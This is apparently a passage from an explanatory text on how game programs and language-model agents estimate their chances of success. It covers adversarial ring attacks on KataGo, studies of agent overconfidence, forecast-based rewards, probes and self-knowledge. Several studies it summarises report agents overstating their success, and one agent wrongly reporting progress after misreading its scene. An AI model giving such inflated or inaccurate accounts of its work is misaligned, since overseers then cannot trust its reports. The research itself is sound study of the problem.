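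More search helps, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's last chance to win each of ten lost games. With the original 1,600 visits it chose a losing move every time, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of the ten. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it found no winning move even with a billion visits. Search averages the network's evaluations, so if the network misjudges every ring, the average is wrong too until the search reaches the capture.

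### How later versions fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the attacker won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the contest with newer networks and trained their own defender through nine rounds of attack and defence.

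| KataGo network | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | More of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

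The same attacker produced both results against the 2022 network, but each later network faced a different attacker, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean the defence got worse. The defences made attacks harder, but none of the networks up to May 2024 was safe. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which the December 2023 network needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally take one back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

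The researchers tested whether the type of network caused the weakness by training a Go program that used a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network. Ring attacks beat it as well. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause. When both players are copies of the same program, neither can attack a ring effectively, so rings survive, and training on those results leads the value output to rate them as safe.

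## Language-model agents asked to forecast their own success

Go and chess programs display a percentage that comes from a network output trained to predict the result. With an agent built on a language model, a user can ask for its chance of success. A *language model* is a program that generates text one short piece, or *token*, at a time. As an agent, it also writes commands, which other software carries out before returning the results as more text. The agent will usually answer the user's question with a number, but often that number does not come from a value estimate.

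### Where a stated probability comes from

Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning. The state is all the text so far, each token is an action, and the reward is typically 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. An actor-critic method would train a critic alongside the language model. *Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) replaces the critic with repeated attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it calculates

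advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

If two of six attempts succeed, the average is 0.33. Each success then has an advantage of 0.67 and each failure one of −0.33, so the update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely. If all six succeed or all six fail, every advantage is zero, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) points out, so the model learns nothing from that task.

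The group average is a crude value estimate, since it measures how often the current policy succeeds from the start of the task. But the algorithm discards it after one update, and the model has no output that reports it. When the trained model writes "80%", it generates those tokens the same way as the rest of its text. The number may still be a good forecast, because the model may have learned a lot about which tasks are hard.

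Instead of asking the agent for a forecast, researchers can train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts success from the language model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. If the agent was trained with a critic, they can also read the critic's output, which directly estimates the chance of success when the reward is 1 for success and γ = 1. The stated probability, the probe and the critic can all disagree, so testing one gives little information about the others.

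### Asking agents before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. Before the task, it could read the existing code but not run or change it. During the task, it saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the attempt, and afterwards it reviewed the finished solution.

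| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% of the attempt | Forecast at 75% | Forecast after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident. It succeeded on 22% of tasks, but its forecasts after reviewing the finished work averaged 77%. Its forecasts before the task averaged 99%, which left almost no room for them to differ between easy and hard tasks.

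The forecasts fell while the agents worked, but the averages for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so the drop was little help in identifying attempts that would fail. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

The *AUROC* measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so an overconfident agent can still score well. In this study, forecasts made before the task scored 0.53 to 0.64, and reviews of finished work scored 0.51 to 0.58. The earlier forecasts scored higher for all three models despite being made with less information, although 100 tasks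 are too few to confirm the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer too optimistic.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, forecasts fell by about the same amount for correct and incorrect solutions (11 and 12 points), and rescaling the original forecasts would have produced better calibration. For the other two models, forecasts fell more for incorrect solutions than for correct ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude), but these differences could be due to chance.

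In *Blind Spots* (2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights. The tasks, such as repairing software or configuring a server, involved typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The researchers then had it attempt every task 32 times, which measures its actual success rate much better than a single attempt would.

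| Model | Success on 100 easier tasks | Average forecast too high by | Success on 89 harder tasks | Average forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

Suvarna and colleagues also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models 0.30 to 0.40. Even GLM-5.2 did worse than if it had forecast its average success rate, 73%, for every task, which would have scored 0.20 or better.

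On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success for themselves. The forecast was fairly accurate for GLM-5.2, which solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), but Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

Newer models are also overconfident. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as agents in simulated homes. Each model attempted 100 tasks, such as putting a key on a table, with 2 to 15 rounds to finish each one. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Before starting, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet by the end and said how confident it was that the list would turn out exactly right. It updated the list and its confidence every round, and assessed the result afterwards.

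The agents generally began by expecting almost complete success. They lowered their expectations as they worked, and their final assessments were more accurate than their first forecasts, though still too optimistic. The agents changed their lists between consecutive reports only 12.5% of the time, but these changes raised accuracy by 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. Of the forecasts they left unchanged, 91% still predicted complete success.

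Some bad forecasts began when an agent misread the scene. One agent dropped its bread, concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten, and reported progress. When agents wrongly reported progress and changed their forecast at the same time, their expected completion rose by 31 points on average, while forecast accuracy fell by 27.

The confidence that models stated before starting a task separated correct from incorrect forecasts with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87. But the tasks ranged from single gestures to chores with several steps, and each model attempted each task only once, so the scores could simply reflect differences in task difficulty.

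None of these studies had agents predict how long they would take. The forecasts in *EmbodiedMonitor* come closest because they concern success within a fixed number of rounds, but an agent could give the same answer whether it expects to need three rounds or all fifteen. A direct test would be to ask the agent how many steps remain and compare its answer with the number it then takes. Failed attempts would need separate treatment because they never reach the goal.

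### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Ordinary training rewards success and not accurate forecasts, but developers can reward both. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara has an agent state its confidence, c, with every action. At the end of the episode, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step earns

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

This is 1 minus the squared difference used in the Brier score. If p is the true chance of success given everything that has happened so far, the expected reward is

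p · [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) · [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p, so an agent earns the most on average by stating the true probability. Suppose p = 0.3. An agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average. If it states 80%, it earns 0.96 when it succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, which averages 0.54. If it states 0%, it earns 0.70 on average.

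Some reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. If the reward is 1 − |c − Y| and p = 0.3, stating 30% would earn 0.58 on average, while stating 0% would earn 0.70. The agent would maximize its expected reward by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

Like a learned success value, the agent's confidence is trained to predict success, but the agent writes it as text. Combining the forecast reward with GRPO also lets the agent learn from tasks it always fails. If all six attempts at a task fail, the success reward alone gives each an advantage of zero, but the forecast reward is 0.96 for an attempt that stated 20% confidence and 0.64 for one that stated 60%. The agent therefore learns to be less confident on such tasks.

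Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, on household tasks described in text, using four versions of the reward. The model's success rate stayed at about 20%, while its average stated confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents were still somewhat overconfident, because only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, which are shorter than failed ones. The *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated and actual success across ten ranges of forecasts, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

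Hathidara acknowledges that much of that improvement came from learning the average success rate. An agent that always stated this average, 5.7%, would have a calibration error close to zero. Better evidence that the agents learned more than the average is that, among the 10% of early steps where they were most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The reward may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. Two of the four versions added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), where c is the stated confidence, to keep c away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus added to the plain Brier reward, an agent whose chance of success is p maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2)/1.4 instead of p, so an agent with no chance of success should state 14%. Where 5.7% of steps succeed, the average stated confidence should be about 18%, and the agent trained with this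 reward averaged 16%.

### Recognising hard tasks or failing attempts

A forecast can be informative because the agent recognises hard tasks or because it notices that a particular attempt is going badly. A forecast based on task difficulty helps people decide what to delegate, but they need to know how the current attempt is going to decide whether to interrupt the agent.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how easily task difficulty and run-level failure are confused when forecasts are judged by a single score. In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecaster who never looks at the attempts gives every attempt at the easy task a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the hard task a 10% chance. The 20 attempts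 form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The forecaster ranks 81 pairs correctly because the success is on the easy task and the failure on the hard one. In another 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so their forecasts tie. The forecaster ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each task.

In large collections of attempts, nearly all pairs of attempts come from different tasks. Across 80,036 attempts by older Llama models at programming tasks, a forecast based only on how often the same model had failed the same task scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that read the first five turns of each attempt scored 0.69 overall but only 0.54 within tasks. In attempts that lasted at least 20 turns, reading the first 20 raised its within-task score to 0.65. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B,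 the within-task score was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping attempts early would be worthwhile only with a within-task score of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

Hathidara scored the agent's stated confidence in the same way, separating differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. In the early steps of the household tasks, training raised the between-task score from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, but only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The within-task score was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change.

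The improvement was clearest at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions. At that step, the overall score rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the within-task score stayed close to chance. The agents had learned to predict which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. However, the within-task comparisons used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

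Over whole episodes, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence did, both before and after training. Successful episodes end sooner, so a late step is more likely to come from an episode that fails. An agent could therefore seem to foresee failure if it merely became less confident as the episode went on.

In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training seemed to help the agent distinguish between attempts. Its within-task score rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But an agent trained only to write its confidence in the correct format scored about the same over those three steps (0.52, compared with 0.51), so the reward for accurate forecasts may not have caused the improvement.

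The live test in a simulated online shop was inconclusive. The agent succeeded in 0.9% of episodes before training and 1.6% after, and only two or three tasks had both successes and failures. On recorded shopping episodes, training had raised the overall score from 0.46 to 0.85, but the recordings contained only about 20 successful steps and one attempt per task.

Hathidara also trained an agent with a critic. The agent never learned to write its confidence in a readable format, so its score of 0.50 doesn't show whether the critic's own estimates were accurate.

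### Value-like estimates inside the model

Even without a critic, a model might compute something like a value in order to choose well. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, motivate this idea with an idealised policy that follows the softmax rule exactly:

ln P(a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Here τ is the temperature and V(s) is a version of the state value adapted to this rule. Subtracting one action's formula from another's cancels V(s). So even in this ideal case, the action probabilities show which action is better and by how much, but not the chance of success.

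Xu and colleagues looked for the missing estimate by training a probe on the activations of small models answering mathematics and science questions. As in Q-learning, training moved each of the probe's estimates towards the next one, and the final estimate towards the actual result. Before a model began its answer, the probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.52 from asking the model for its confidence and 0.62 from the length of the question alone. For the smallest model, question length beat the probe on both sets of questions.

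The probe needed less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Xu and colleagues call these activations "value neurons". Setting them to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 37%. Setting randomly chosen activations to zero instead gave an accuracy of 77%. Accuracy on factual questions changed little. The model evidently needs the value neurons for reasoning, but it may not use them as estimates of success. They may include unusually large activations that many later calculations depend on. The researchers call their evidence preliminary. A stronger test, like the intervention tests of stated reasons, would raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model changes its approach, for example by abandoning a line of reasoning.

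Probes have also predicted failure in agents. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that after one round of a text-based crafting task, probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for one model and 0.86 for another. In a shopping task, the AUROC for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. These scores compare episodes from different tasks, so the probes may mainly have detected how hard each task was. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same programming tasks and found that probes gave only a weak signal early on.

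Success may also be harder to predict from activations when much of the work is still to come. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict success before a model starts its answer. For one model set to reason at length, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a more flexible one scored 0.76. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) instead proposes probing an agent at every step and labeling each step by running the agent's policy onward from it. These labels can differ between two attempts at the same task, so they are better for testing whether a probe detects a failing attempt.

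### Reports of learned decision weights

A model might also be able to report how it weighs its options, which comes closer to explaining a choice. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people and characters. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for each character, who preferred the option with the higher

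score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x an attribute on a common scale. The score works like a Q-value for an agent that always takes the highest-valued action. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

The researchers used the models' new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50, so they accounted for about 25% to 30% of the variation. The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, stated weights that correlated with the learned ones at 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not relying on common sense.

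Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers compared the models' reports with weights inferred from their actual choices, so the results are evidence that the reports are partly faithful to the policy. They don't show how the models produced the reports. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to describe them, without the models inspecting their own decision process. Since both models learned from the same 5,000 examples, one could check whether each describes its own learned weights better than the other's.

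### Testing for privileged access

That comparison would test for *privileged access*, meaning information about a model's own state that the model has but an outside observer doesn't. Researchers usually train two models on the same record of how one of them behaves, then ask both to predict what that one will do. If it has privileged access, it should predict itself better than the other model does. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024, as Plunkett and colleagues recount, but later results are mixed.

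*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Both improved with training, but each predicted the other's answers as well as the other model did.

Models also seem to have little advantage over other models in predicting whether their own answers will be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A much smaller model trained on the records of eight models predicted Llama3-70B's correctness more accurately than Llama's own confidence did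 without training.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues found something similar for whole tasks in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). They asked models such as GPT-4o how well they would predict missing facts in tables. They reported that these ratings were less reliable than measures an outsider could calculate from the models' predictions without knowing the correct answers.

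*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of privileged access. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other. On factual questions where only one of the two was right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics.

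This suggests that activations contain some information about whether a particular model can recall a particular fact. The 5% may overstate how much, because the comparison uses questions on which the models disagree. If the outside probe has learned to recognise when its own model knows the answer, it will be wrong on exactly these questions. A model also may not use the information a trained probe can extract when it states its confidence.

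None of these tests involved an agent forecasting the outcome of a task with many steps. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster was a separate copy of the agent, so it had no access to the working agent's activations. Its forecasts before the task had a modest AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that scored 0.84 using only features of the task, though on a different set of programming problems.

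Agents' forecasts so far could therefore be guesses about task difficulty. To test this, researchers could train an agent and an unrelated model on the same record of the agent's attempts, then have both forecast the outcome of new attempts as they unfold. They would have to compare attempts at the same task, because across different tasks both could score well just by recognising which tasks are hard.
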